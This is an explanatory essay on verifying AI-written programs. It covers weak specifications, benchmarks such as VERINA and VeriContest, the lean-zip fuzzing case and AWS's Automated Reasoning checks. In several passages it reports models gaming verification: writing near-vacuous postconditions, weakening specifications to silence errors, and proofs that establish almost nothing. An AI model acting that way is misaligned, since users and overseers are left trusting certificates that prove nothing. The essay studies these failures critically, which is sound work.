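| Can a number overflow? | `int` has no limits. For number types with a declared range, Dafny checks that results fit | Verus checks arithmetic on Rust's fixed-size integers |
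| How long does it take to run? | Not checked | Not checked |
| Do outside functions behave as described? | Assumed | Assumed |

A postcondition applies only when a function returns, so if the verifier doesn't check termination, a function that loops forever satisfies any postcondition, including "the result is both 1 and 2". *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* lists infinite loops among the cheats it guards against.

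Neither tool limits running time unless the author builds a count of steps into the program and its specification. A version of `Max` that compared every element with every other one could meet the same specification but be too slow to use on a large array. The tools don't check memory use either, so a correct program can still run out of memory and crash.

Programs also depend on code that the verifier does not check, such as an operating system's function for reading a file. The author writes down what the function is supposed to do, and the verifier assumes this description is correct. If it is wrong, the program can fail even though the proof is valid. VeruSAGE-Bench uses the same mechanism to isolate its tasks. Verus checks only the function the model is working on and assumes that every other function in the file meets its specification. This is sound because the original project had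 already verified the other functions.

The rest of the trusted base depends on how each tool produces its formulas and executable code. Dafny translates the program and specification into Boogie, an intermediate verification language whose verifier generates the formulas for Z3. It separately translates the code into a language such as C# or Java, whose compiler builds it. A mistake in the first translation could make Dafny accept an incorrect program, and a mistake in the second could introduce an error into a correct one. Verus programs are written in Rust, so the Rust compiler can build them without a translation into another language once the proof annotations are removed. Users still have to trust that compiler, Z3, Verus's model of Rust's behavior, and the specifications Verus assumes for Rust's standard library.

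## Programs whose specification the model also writes

A user asks an AI system, in plain English, for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. The system returns code, a specification and a proof that the code meets the specification. Unlike in vericoding, the model has written the specification itself, so the user gets a proof of whatever the model took "sort" to mean. One possible reply is this Dafny program:

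```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires only that the result be in order, as an empty list is, so Dafny accepts the program.

Requiring the right length as well doesn't help much, because for [3, 1, 3] a program could then return [0, 0, 0]. Requiring the same elements but ignoring repeats would allow [1, 3]. The counts have to match too, which takes one more line:

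```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each element occurs. With both postconditions, the only acceptable result for [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3], and Dafny rejects the program that returns an empty list.

### Too weak and too strong

A specification is too weak if an incorrect program can meet it, and too strong if a correct program can fail it. For a sorting program, requiring only that the output be in order is too weak, because the program could add or drop elements. Requiring the output to contain the same elements the same number of times, with each strictly smaller than the next, is too strong. No program can meet that requirement for [3, 1, 3], because the two 3s have to end up side by side.

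Specifications that are too weak usually do more harm than those that are too strong, as with theorem statements in Lean. If a specification is too strong, the proof tends to fail, or the program does more than the user needed.

Preconditions have the opposite effect because they restrict the caller. If the model adds `requires |a| == 0`, callers may pass only empty lists, and the program that returns an empty list now meets both postconditions. An overly strict precondition therefore makes the whole specification too weak.

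Benchmarks look for both faults by testing the specification on examples. A positive test pairs an input with a correct output, and a specification that rejects the pair is too strong. A negative test pairs an input with a wrong output, and a specification that accepts the pair is too weak. Here are four tests for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Output | Type of test | In order | Strictly increasing, same counts | In order, same counts |
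|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] | Positive | Accepts | **Rejects** | Accepts |
| [] | Negative | **Accepts** | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 3] | Negative | **Accepts** | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 3] | Negative | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The entries in bold reveal a fault. Such tests can show that a specification is wrong but not that it is right. For example, these four would not detect the fault in a specification that allows any output for lists of more than a thousand elements.

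Researchers often call the two desirable properties of a specification soundness and completeness, but they don't agree on which is which. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls a specification sound if only correct programs meet it, whereas *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) calls it sound if every correct program does.

### VERINA and the claim of 96.8%

VERINA is a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. Of these, 108 are translations from older Dafny collections, and the other 81 are adapted from student submissions to a course on program verification. Each task has a description in English, reference code, a reference specification and a set of tests, typically 5 positive and 12 negative. A model can attempt the code, the specification or the proof separately.

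In the 2026 version of their paper, Ye and colleagues report that the best model, OpenAI's o3, was given one attempt at each task. It wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and specifications that were both sound and complete for 52.3%, but found a proof for only 4.9%.

The proof figure was out of date before that version appeared. On 3 December 2025, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) announced Harmonic's result on the Lean forum and said that it concerned "the verification part" of the benchmark. Aristotle received the reference code and specifications instead of writing them, so the 96.8% does not measure how well it turns a request into a specification.

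The figure also includes failures of the benchmark. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements, confirming that the code meets the specification in 85% of the tasks, and disproved 23. The reference code and specification therefore contradicted each other in about one task in eight, even though at least two of VERINA's authors had reviewed every task and every reference specification had passed its tests.

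One of the 23 concerns a function that returns the k most common numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the postcondition breaks ties by first appearance, so 4 should come before 1. The reference code evidently doesn't follow this rule. Harmonic's post describes the case once as a bug in the algorithm and once as a badly stated postcondition. The disproof shows only that the code doesn't satisfy the postcondition, not which of the two is wrong.

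Later results on VERINA also concern proofs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) compared provers on the tasks whose reference code and specification agree, and found that agents based on Claude Code did best, with Aristotle close behind. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* ranks the company's own prover first. The vericoding benchmark used VERINA's tasks but asked for code as well as proofs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the nine models tested on that benchmark solved 25.4% of these tasks between them. The models dated from 2025 and had few attempts per task.

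### VeriContest and a proof of almost nothing

VeriContest gives more recent scores for specifications. Its first version, from May 2026, had 946 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with a Verus specification, a proof, and code that an online judge had accepted. A revised version has 1,006. Xie and colleagues wrote the first 91 by hand and used a coding agent for the rest, and at least two experts reviewed each problem.

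GPT-5.5 had the highest score on each of these four tasks, with one attempt per problem:

| What the model had to write | 946 problems | 1,006 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Code, from the English description | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Specification, from the English description | 48.3% | 57.2% |
| Proof, with code and specification given | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| All three, from the English description | 5.3% | 6.8% |

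The model is the same in both columns, so the nine-point rise for specifications presumably comes from changes to the benchmark and its grading. Small differences on this task shouldn't be taken too seriously.

Most of GPT-5.5's failures (72%) were syntax errors, which Verus reports at once. About 12% of all its specifications were well-formed but didn't match the reference, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. These mismatches are the dangerous failures, although some may be harmless. The grading requires a precondition equivalent to the reference, so a specification that omits a limit on input size fails, even though a program that verifies without the limit handles more inputs than the user asked for.

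One of Opus 4.7's answers was dangerous. The problem is to find the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or return [−1, −1] if the value isn't there. Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search, with this as its entire postcondition:

```rust
ensures result.len() == 2
```

In one VeriContest example, Verus accepted the proof, and the code passed every test. The program does what the user wanted, but the proof establishes only that it returns two numbers, so a program that always returned [7, 7] would satisfy the same postcondition. VeriContest caught the weak postcondition because it had a reference specification and a set of wrong outputs, which someone asking for a new program does not have.

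GPT-5.5 wrote a much better specification for the same problem, but Verus rejected its proof. A user who checks only whether Verus accepted the result would prefer Opus 4.7's answer.

Experts make this kind of mistake too. To test the reference specifications, Xie and colleagues generated wrong outputs by introducing bugs into correct programs and by altering correct results directly. This produced an average of about 2,250 negative tests per problem. They translated the postconditions into ordinary programs and ran them on these tests. The translation and testing worked for 85% of the problems and exposed 60 weak postconditions. The postcondition for the search problem above originally allowed [−9, −8]. Another, for a problem about dividing up tomato and cheese slices, allowed an empty answer even when a solution existed. Including faults that people found by reading, 132 specifications,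 or 13% of the benchmark, needed correction.

### Proofs got easier, and specifications are harder to check

Xie and colleagues concluded that both proofs and specifications were bottlenecks, but for proofs this soon changed. Much of the difficulty came from allowing only one attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 itself used Verus's error messages to raise its success rate from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten.

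In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Asymptotic reported a complete solution of the proof task in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Asymptotic verifies Rust code for customers, and its tool restates each Verus specification, translates it and the Rust code into Lean, and has agents prove the resulting theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, covering 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20. The company also tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and the model proved 49 within ten rounds. Opus 5.5 may have seen those reference proofs, which had been public since May, but there were no existing Lean proofs for it to have seen.

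Opus 5.5 worked from the benchmark's specifications throughout. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how much of their result carries over to customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications.

Repeated attempts don't help with specifications the way they do with proofs, because a weak specification produces no error message. If the model is allowed to edit both, repeated attempts can make the specification worse, since weakening it is often the easiest way to get rid of the error messages.

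### Comparing the specification with the code

If there is no reference specification, the code itself can help reveal when a specification is weak. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) presents a Dafny benchmark of 2,389 problems that works this way. Most come from LeetCode, and an AI model wrote the rest from combinations of topics.

An ordinary verifier checks that the code's output always meets the specification. VeriEquivBench's equivalence score also requires that no other output meets it. To test this, a script takes an arbitrary output that meets the specification and has Dafny try to prove that it equals the code's output. Suppose a function returns the larger of a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 3 and b = 5, the code returns 5, but the specification is too weak to rule out 4, so the proof fails.

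The program at the start of this section fails the same check. Its code returns an empty list, but [1, 2] is also in order, so it satisfies the postconditions too. Once the postconditions also require each number to appear as often as it does in the input, only one list of numbers satisfies them, and a correct sorting program passes.

Many published specifications fail this test. In DafnySynthesis 76% passed, compared with 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench, although DafnyBench was not designed to measure this.

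However, a correct specification can also fail. If the user asks for customers sorted by age, two customers of the same age may come in either order. A specification that allows both orders is faithful to the request, but the equivalence check will reject it because the code produces only one of them. Dafny may also fail to find a proof that exists.

The more serious limitation is that the code and specification can agree and both be wrong. A program that returns an empty list, with the postcondition "the result is empty", gets a full score. In tests on 300 newly composed problems, with four attempts each, GPT-5 had the highest equivalence score, at 2.65%, but the code and specifications that matched were often simplified versions of what the user had asked for.

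Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which a model translates the specification back into English for the user to compare with the request. In their experiments, another AI model made this comparison instead of a user. No answer to the new problems passed both steps, although Claude Sonnet 4 had passed both on 76% of the older and simpler CloverBench. The models tested date from 2025, and later progress on proofs suggests that newer ones would do much better on the first step. The new benchmark is also less solid than its size suggests, because only 161 of its problems have a specification that both describes the task fully and passes the equivalence check.

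### Verified programs that run out of time

Users usually leave some requirements unstated. For example, they expect a program to finish in a reasonable time, which Dafny doesn't normally check. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *AxDafny*. Their June 2026 system receives the English problem and a finished specification, and writes the code and the proof. The model is not allowed to change the specification, so weak specifications written by the model can't explain the results.

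On 250 competition problems, AxDafny produced verified programs for 56.4%, ranging from 75% of the easy ones to 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 managed 11.6% in a single attempt. Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the competition's own tests:

| | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
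| Easy (100 problems) | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium (100 problems) | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Of the 127 verified programs, 89 failed, none by giving a wrong answer. This is evidence that the proofs and specifications were sound, but a programmer in a competition would have scored nothing for those programs. A slow method that follows the specification step by step is often the easiest to prove correct, so requiring only that a program pass the verifier favors slow methods. Translating the programs into Python also slowed them, because Dafny's versions of sets and maps are slower than Python's own.

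### VCG, a product that labels its unverified parts

Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents, sells this approach to software developers as VCG. The user describes a program in English and gets a Python package. Everything that follows, including the figures, comes from the company's undated post *VCG*, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figures.

VCG divides the request into components and writes a Dafny specification, implementation and proof for each. If Dafny accepts the proof, VCG translates the Dafny code into Python and provides a certificate with the component. If not, a model writes the component directly in Python. The package includes a file that lists the verified components, and a program that calls an unverified one gets a warning. This design is sensible because developers can use the list to decide where to focus testing.

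Before the launch, the company audited its own certificates and found that in about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted, the postconditions didn't mention anything defined in the specification, so the proofs established almost nothing. VCG now rejects such proofs. All 6,169 verified components in its tests pass the check, which is expected if the check works, since components that fail it are rejected. The company acknowledges that the check is limited, because it looks only at which names appear in the postcondition. It would reject a sorting function whose postcondition guarantees nothing, but not one whose specification defines "sorted" as "in order" without requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input.

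The test results suggest that faults of this kind are common:

| Tests | Programs that passed | Problems with a verified main function |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 94.4% | 95% |
| HumanEval+ | 81.3% | 95% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 60.8% | 70% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 66.9% | 85% |

HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but about 80 times as many tests. Almost 19% of the programs failed these tests, although proofs should be most useful here because they cover the unusual inputs that a short list of tests leaves out. Only 5% of the problems lacked a verified main function, so most of the failures must have involved code that Dafny had accepted.

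VCG, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, also scored 14 to 16 percentage points lower on three of the four test sets than Opus 4.7 did when it wrote the Python directly in one go. The company attributes most of the difference to the "spec-fidelity gap", its term for a specification drifting from the request, and thinks Opus 4.7 may also have memorized some of the problems. Its own breakdown for LiveCodeBench only partly supports the first explanation. About 3% of all the programs gave a wrong answer, while 12% crashed and 10% ran out of time. A misread request can cause a crash, but the timeouts look more like the problem AxDafny had.

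Emergence AI recommends using a plain model if only passing tests matters. A developer who chooses VCG gets certificates but fewer working programs, and has to read the specifications to know what the certificates prove.

### Asking the user what they meant

Few users can read a specification in Dafny, and a translation back into English helps only if it is accurate and the user notices what is missing. Another approach is to have the model write several specifications and ask the user about the differences. For the sorting function, one version might require only that the output be in order, and another might also require that it contain the same elements as the input. The system could then ask, "May the result leave out some of your numbers?", which users can answer without reading Dafny.

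*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes a systematic method, developed at Amazon Web Services, for finding ambiguities in a user's rules. Acar and Goldweber tested it on security rules such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." An AI model might take this to mean that a request needs any valid credential, that both sides must present certificates, or that the request must also carry a signed payment token. A solver orders these readings from strongest to weakest. A model then compares neighbouring readings to find the weakest one that still guarantees what the user wants and the strongest one that the user's words imply. Anything between those two is ambiguous, and the system can ask the user about it.

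A company needs the first reading to enforce the rule, because any weaker reading could let a violation through. But customers who rely on the rule need the second, since a stronger one would assume protection the company never promised.

The solver's part of this is exact, but a language model still judges each reading against the English sentence. In 20 cases that experts reviewed, the method never chose a reading too weak to enforce, while choosing the most common reading gave one that was too weak in 25% of cases. In another 152 cases, Acar and Goldweber read only the choices that another AI model had flagged as suspicious, and found three that were too weak. The choices nobody read may include others.

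## lean-zip: bugs outside the proof of a verified program

In early 2026, an AI model produced lean-zip, a rewrite in Lean of the widely used compression library zlib. The model also proved that decompressing lean-zip's output gives back the original data. That April, Kiran Gopinathan had another AI agent try to break lean-zip. The agent found no error in the proved code, but it found one bug in Lean's runtime and another in a part of lean-zip that had no theorems.

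### The round-trip theorem

Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO ran the original experiment with Claude, using no special tools for proving theorems. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core, and this version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved theorems about it and began work on a faster version, with a proof that the two are equivalent. AI Engineer (2026), a summary of a conference talk, reports that the conversion took about a week and the proof was 32,000 lines long.

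The main theorem is that if you compress any data smaller than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes), at any compression level, and decompress the result, you get exactly the original data.

The size limit is a by-product of the proof. Lean's logic requires proof that a recursive function always stops, and one way to ensure this is to give the function a counter, called fuel, that drops at each step. The proof must then show that the fuel never runs out too early. According to de Moura, Claude chose a size limit that was sufficient to finish the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. Claude therefore shaped the formal statement as well as the proof, but this did no harm because the theorem states the limit explicitly. By June, Lean's slides showed a version without the limit, in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers any data that fits.

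De Moura describes the human guidance as minimal, but he doesn't make clear who chose the properties to prove. In his account, the code and its tests came before the theorems, but in the conference summary, the model first turned the plain-language requirement into a formal specification.

Senjak and Hofmann (2016) had already proved a theorem of this kind in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*. They used the proof assistant Coq to show that their own DEFLATE compressor and decompressor were inverse to each other. They also wrote a formal specification of the format, because they found the official standard unclear in places. In 2026, lean-zip was new in that a general-purpose AI model had done nearly all the work.

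### What a round trip leaves out

A round-trip theorem is easy to satisfy with a program that does nothing:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Option ByteArray := some data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = some data := rfl
```

If a "compressor" returns its input unchanged, decompression can always recover the data. The tests lean-zip passed show that it is not such a program, but they are also most of the evidence that its output is in the right format for other programs to read. De Moura writes that the tests confirmed "behavioral equivalence" with the C library, which is too strong, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

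The round-trip theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't guarantee what happens when the program decompresses other files. People decompress files that they have downloaded or received by email. Some are damaged, and an attacker may have built others to crash the program or take it over.

Not all of the package was Lean code, either. In March, the README for kim-em's *lean-zip* introduced the package as "bindings" that let Lean programs call the existing C libraries zlib and Zstandard. Its examples use `Zlib.compress`, whereas the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`. A programmer who followed the README could presumably have installed lean-zip and run the old C code without using the proved functions.

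### A hundred million attempts to break it

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan describes testing lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the C bindings so that the test would reach the Lean code.

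Lean programs compile to C, so Claude could use the standard tools for finding faults in C programs:

- AFL++ changes sample files slightly and keeps the changes that make the program run new parts of its code.
- AddressSanitizer and Valgrind detect reads and writes outside the memory that a program has reserved.
- UBSan detects operations whose result the C language leaves undefined.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours to test compression, decompression and the unpacking of ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 test files modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, four inputs crashed the program. The tools found one memory error in Lean's runtime and none in the C code that Lean had generated from lean-zip.

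That result is impressive, especially compared with the security record of the original C library, zlib. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists recent security fixes to zlib, including one for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

However, the round-trip theorem explains only part of this result. In ordinary Lean code, a program can't read past the end of an array, because Lean requires either a proof that the position exists or a check while the program runs. Even lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems, produced no memory errors of its own. Programmers get much of this protection from any memory-safe language. Gopinathan also reports only crashes and memory errors, not a comparison of decompressed data with the original, so the test provides little evidence about the property Claude had proved.

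### An overflow in Lean's runtime

A compiled Lean program relies on a runtime, support code written largely in C and C++ that handles tasks such as reserving memory. When a program requests an array of bytes, the runtime adds a small amount for bookkeeping to the requested size and reserves the total. The total has to fit in 64 bits, so if the requested size is close to the largest 64-bit number, the total wraps round to a small number, as a three-digit counter at 998 would show 022 after 24 more steps. The runtime then reserves a tiny block of memory, and a file read can write far more data into it than it can hold.

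This is a heap buffer overflow, a kind of bug attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, but put a program at risk only if the program requested an extremely large array.

The theorem doesn't exclude this bug because it is about lean-zip's functions as Lean's logic defines them. In that logic, an array is a sequence of bytes, with no block of memory to overflow. The compiler and runtime are in the trusted base, which means their correctness is assumed without proof.

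A compiled Lean program depends on the runtime every time it runs, but a theorem about prime numbers depends on it only while Lean checks the proof, and anyone can recheck that proof with a kernel that doesn't use that runtime. Gopinathan's statement that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct is therefore too broad.

Lean's developers fixed the overflow within days. According to the notes for Lean 4.29.1 (2026), released on 14 April, the faulty code now gives an out-of-memory error. The developers also added checks wherever a similar calculation could overflow, so future mistakes of this kind should cause a crash rather than a memory error. The same day, they released Lean 4.28.1 (2026) with the same fix for people still using the previous series.

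### A parser without a specification

The second bug was in lean-zip's own parser, which reads the size of each file from a header in the ZIP archive. The parser requested that much memory without checking the size first. An archive with a false, enormous file size in its header could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash. This is a denial of service, which lets an attacker stop the program but not take control of it. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the real size of the archive.

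The same unchecked number led to both bugs, because the parser's oversized request exposed the fault in the runtime. Fixing the runtime removes the more serious danger, but a bad archive can still crash the parser. Lean's release notes cover only the runtime, and the lean-zip project doesn't appear to have announced a fix for the parser.

Nobody had written a specification for this part of lean-zip, so there was nothing for Lean to check. A suitable one needn't have been complicated:

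```lean
def safeSize (claimed fileSize : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if claimed ≤ fileSize then some claimed else none

theorem safeSize_le {claimed fileSize n : Nat}
    (h : safeSize claimed fileSize = some n) : n ≤ fileSize := by
  unfold safeSize at h
  split at h
  · cases h; assumption
  · cases h
```

The function accepts a claimed size only if it is no larger than the archive, and the theorem guarantees this for every pair of numbers. The parser would still have to call the function before requesting memory.

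Even if Claude had proved another round-trip theorem, that unpacking any archive created by lean-zip returns the original files, the parser could still have crashed on a malicious archive. The theorem would not have covered such an archive, because lean-zip would never create one. To rule out the bug, somebody had to think of malicious archives and write a requirement that covered them.

### The argument over the headline

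Gopinathan's headline, "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug", annoyed many readers. They took it to mean that Lean had accepted a false proof, though Gopinathan concedes in the post that both bugs were outside what the proofs cover. Critics pointed out that the theorem still held. One argued that someone who finds a bug in a file that a test suite never covered wouldn't announce that the tests had proved the program correct.

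Gopinathan replied that users run the whole program. If a thief exploits an overflow to empty someone's account, it's no comfort to the victim that the fault was in the runtime, particularly if the seller advertised the software as verified.

The critics are right about the proof, and the headline is hard to defend as written, whether "this program" means the functions in the theorem or everything the user runs. Gopinathan didn't find a bug in those functions, and Lean never proved the whole program correct. The post also describes the code left after the removals as purely verified, although it later says the archive parser had no theorems.

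But Gopinathan is right about what users need, and had good reason to object to the publicity. In *Lean*, the slides for a talk on 30 March, de Moura (2026) said that the AI had proved the code correct: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." A reader would not guess from this that the theorem had a size limit, or that the package contained code with no theorems. By 8 May, in another talk titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) had replaced those words with a better description, "Round-trip correctness, every compression level, machine-checked", but he still said that the AI had "proved the code correct".

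Earlier research on verified software found the same pattern. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Colyer, 2017) summarises a study by Fonseca and colleagues, who found 16 bugs in three distributed systems. Two were in the specifications. Most came from wrong assumptions about the unverified components around the proved code, and appeared in the few hundred lines that connect the two. *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017) quotes the researchers as saying that they found no bugs in the proved protocols in more than eight months of searching. Gopinathan cites a similar result for CompCert, a C compiler in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps.

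These results are a good argument for verification, because they suggest that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover. They also show that the place to look for remaining bugs is the code the proofs don't cover.

### A sentence that the theorem supports

"This library is verified" leaves readers to guess which code and which property the speaker has in mind. For the version that Gopinathan tested, a more accurate sentence would be: "For any data under 1 GiB and any compression level, lean-zip's Lean decompressor recovers exactly what its Lean compressor was given." Other things that a user might reasonably expect depend on different evidence:

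| What a user might expect | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Compressing and decompressing returns the original data | The theorem, up to its size limit, if the compiler and runtime work correctly |
| Other programs can read the compressed data | Mainly the test suite |
| A damaged or hostile file can't corrupt memory | Lean's rules for arrays and the fuzzing, if the runtime works correctly |
| A hostile ZIP archive can't crash the program | Nothing: the fuzzing found a crash |

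*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) makes a narrower claim about another compression library. AI agents proved properties of the existing C code instead of rewriting it, so the theorems address memory safety directly. The claim is limited to 22 theorems about listed components, under stated preconditions, and people kept control of the specifications. The work also exposed undefined behaviour in one part of the code.

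*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives a fuller list of what users must still trust. It covers Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, which engineers are verifying by translating its Rust code into Lean. The theorems establish that the code meets formal versions of the relevant standards and never panics (Rust's term for failing abruptly). Users still have to trust the runtime platform, the code that calls the library, and the specifications of its public functions.

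The SymCrypt theorems also don't show that the code keeps secrets from an attacker who measures how long it takes to run. De Moura's essay uses this kind of leak as an example of what a proof can catch. A proof can catch it only if the specification includes timing. The SymCrypt team instead tests the compiled code for leaks.

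## Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that checks chatbots' answers. If an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she can have a refund, the service translates the answer into logic and tests whether it follows from the airline's refund policy. The service is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications that use language models. AWS released a preview in December 2024 and made the service generally available in August 2025.

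A Lean proof is already in a formal language when it reaches the checker, but a refund policy and a chatbot's answer are in English, so AWS uses language models to translate both into a formal language. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, explains how this works and reports Amazon's own tests.

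### From a policy document to rules

The first translation happens before the chatbot answers anyone. The service splits the policy document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes variables and rules for them in the input language of SMT solvers. The description of a park's entrance fees, for example, might produce this rule:

```
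(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

In the low season, the fee is 75% of the base fee. If the model makes a syntax error, the service sends it the error message and the model tries again. The service then combines the rules from all the passages. It merges variables that a text-similarity measure groups together, and renames variables that share a name but fall into different groups.

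Experts can then vet the result, but don't have to. The service warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules, and displays the rules in template English ("if … then …") for people who can't read the formal version. Experts can also write test questions with expected verdicts, or have a solver generate test cases from the rules. Vetting a long policy still takes a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

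### From an answer to a verdict

The second translation happens each time the chatbot answers. A language model turns the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the conclusion that the park allows entry.

To catch mistranslations, three models translate the same text and a solver compares the results. A translation supports a pair of P and C if "P implies C" follows from it and it doesn't make P impossible. The pair's confidence score is the share of translations that support it, and by default the service requires support from all three. If two models read an answer as saying that the visitor can't get in and the third reads it as saying that she can, the two readings score 2/3 and 1/3, so both fail.

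The translations don't have to be identical. Suppose two models write that $50 is enough and the third writes that $60 is enough. The $60 claim follows from the $50 claim, so it scores 3/3, while the $50 claim scores only 2/3. The service would test the $60 claim against the policy and report the $50 claim as ambiguous.

A solver then tests each surviving pair against the policy's rules, M. The notation M ∧ P ⊨ C means that C is true in every case that fits both the rules and the premises. The examples below assume a policy under which employees get parental leave if, and only if, they have worked for the company for at least a year and have filed a form:

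| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence below the threshold | "They can take it then." |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "You have worked here for minus two years, so you get leave." |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | "You have worked here for three months, so you get leave." |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | "You have worked here for two years and filed the form, so you get leave." |
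| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows from M ∧ P | "You have worked here for two years, so you get leave." |

Two more verdicts cover text that is too long or that the models can't express in the policy's variables.

The service applies these tests in order, checking for Impossible before Valid. This order matters because contradictory premises imply every conclusion, as with the vacuous Lean theorems. Without the earlier test, the solver could approve any conclusion about an employee with minus two years of service.

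### Getting into the park for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the admission with credits, which are worth $1 each and come in lots of five for $3. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

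A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough money. The arithmetic depends on whether she buys credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash still owed after using credits | $32.50 | $23.125 |
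| Plus the price of the credits | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Plus 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

With 15 credits, she gets in with six cents to spare. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer, both models calculated $35.75 and approved it. Both had ruled out using the credits because doing so reduces the discount.

Amazon's service returned Satisfiable, with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which she doesn't. That result is enough to stop a wrong approval, but it is lenient for a false answer. She asked whether she could visit, and the correct answer is yes. The formal rules don't specify how many credits she buys, so the solver would return Invalid only if she got in regardless of the number.

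### Ten wrong approvals out of 179

For the main test, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, an existing set of questions whose answers depend on conditions in a source document. They took 377 valid answers and added 186 items that the service shouldn't approve. They made 172 of these by altering valid answers: removing a necessary condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. The other 14 were questions that the document doesn't answer. They ran all 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the policies, so the service used the rules as the models had extracted them.

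At the strictest setting, which requires all three translations to agree, the results were:

| | Approved as Valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other items | 10 | 548 |

Amazon defines soundness, its headline measure, as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. With 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, soundness is 99.4%. This is a much weaker property than the logical soundness expected of Lean's kernel.

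The results look less impressive to someone who has received an approved answer, because 10 of the 179 approved answers (5.6%) were wrong. The service also approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers (14.9%).

A service that approved nothing would have a soundness rate of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall, the share of valid answers approved. Another weakness is that the soundness rate depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the service approved valid and invalid answers at the same rates as in this test, but 95% of the chatbot's answers were valid, the soundness rate would rise to 99.9% and only about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong. If half the answers were valid, the soundness rate would still be 99.1%, but about 11% of approvals would be wrong, a seventeenfold increase in the risk for a person who relies on an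 approval.

These figures are also based on few mistakes. Each item was run three times, so the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four items.

### Language models as judges

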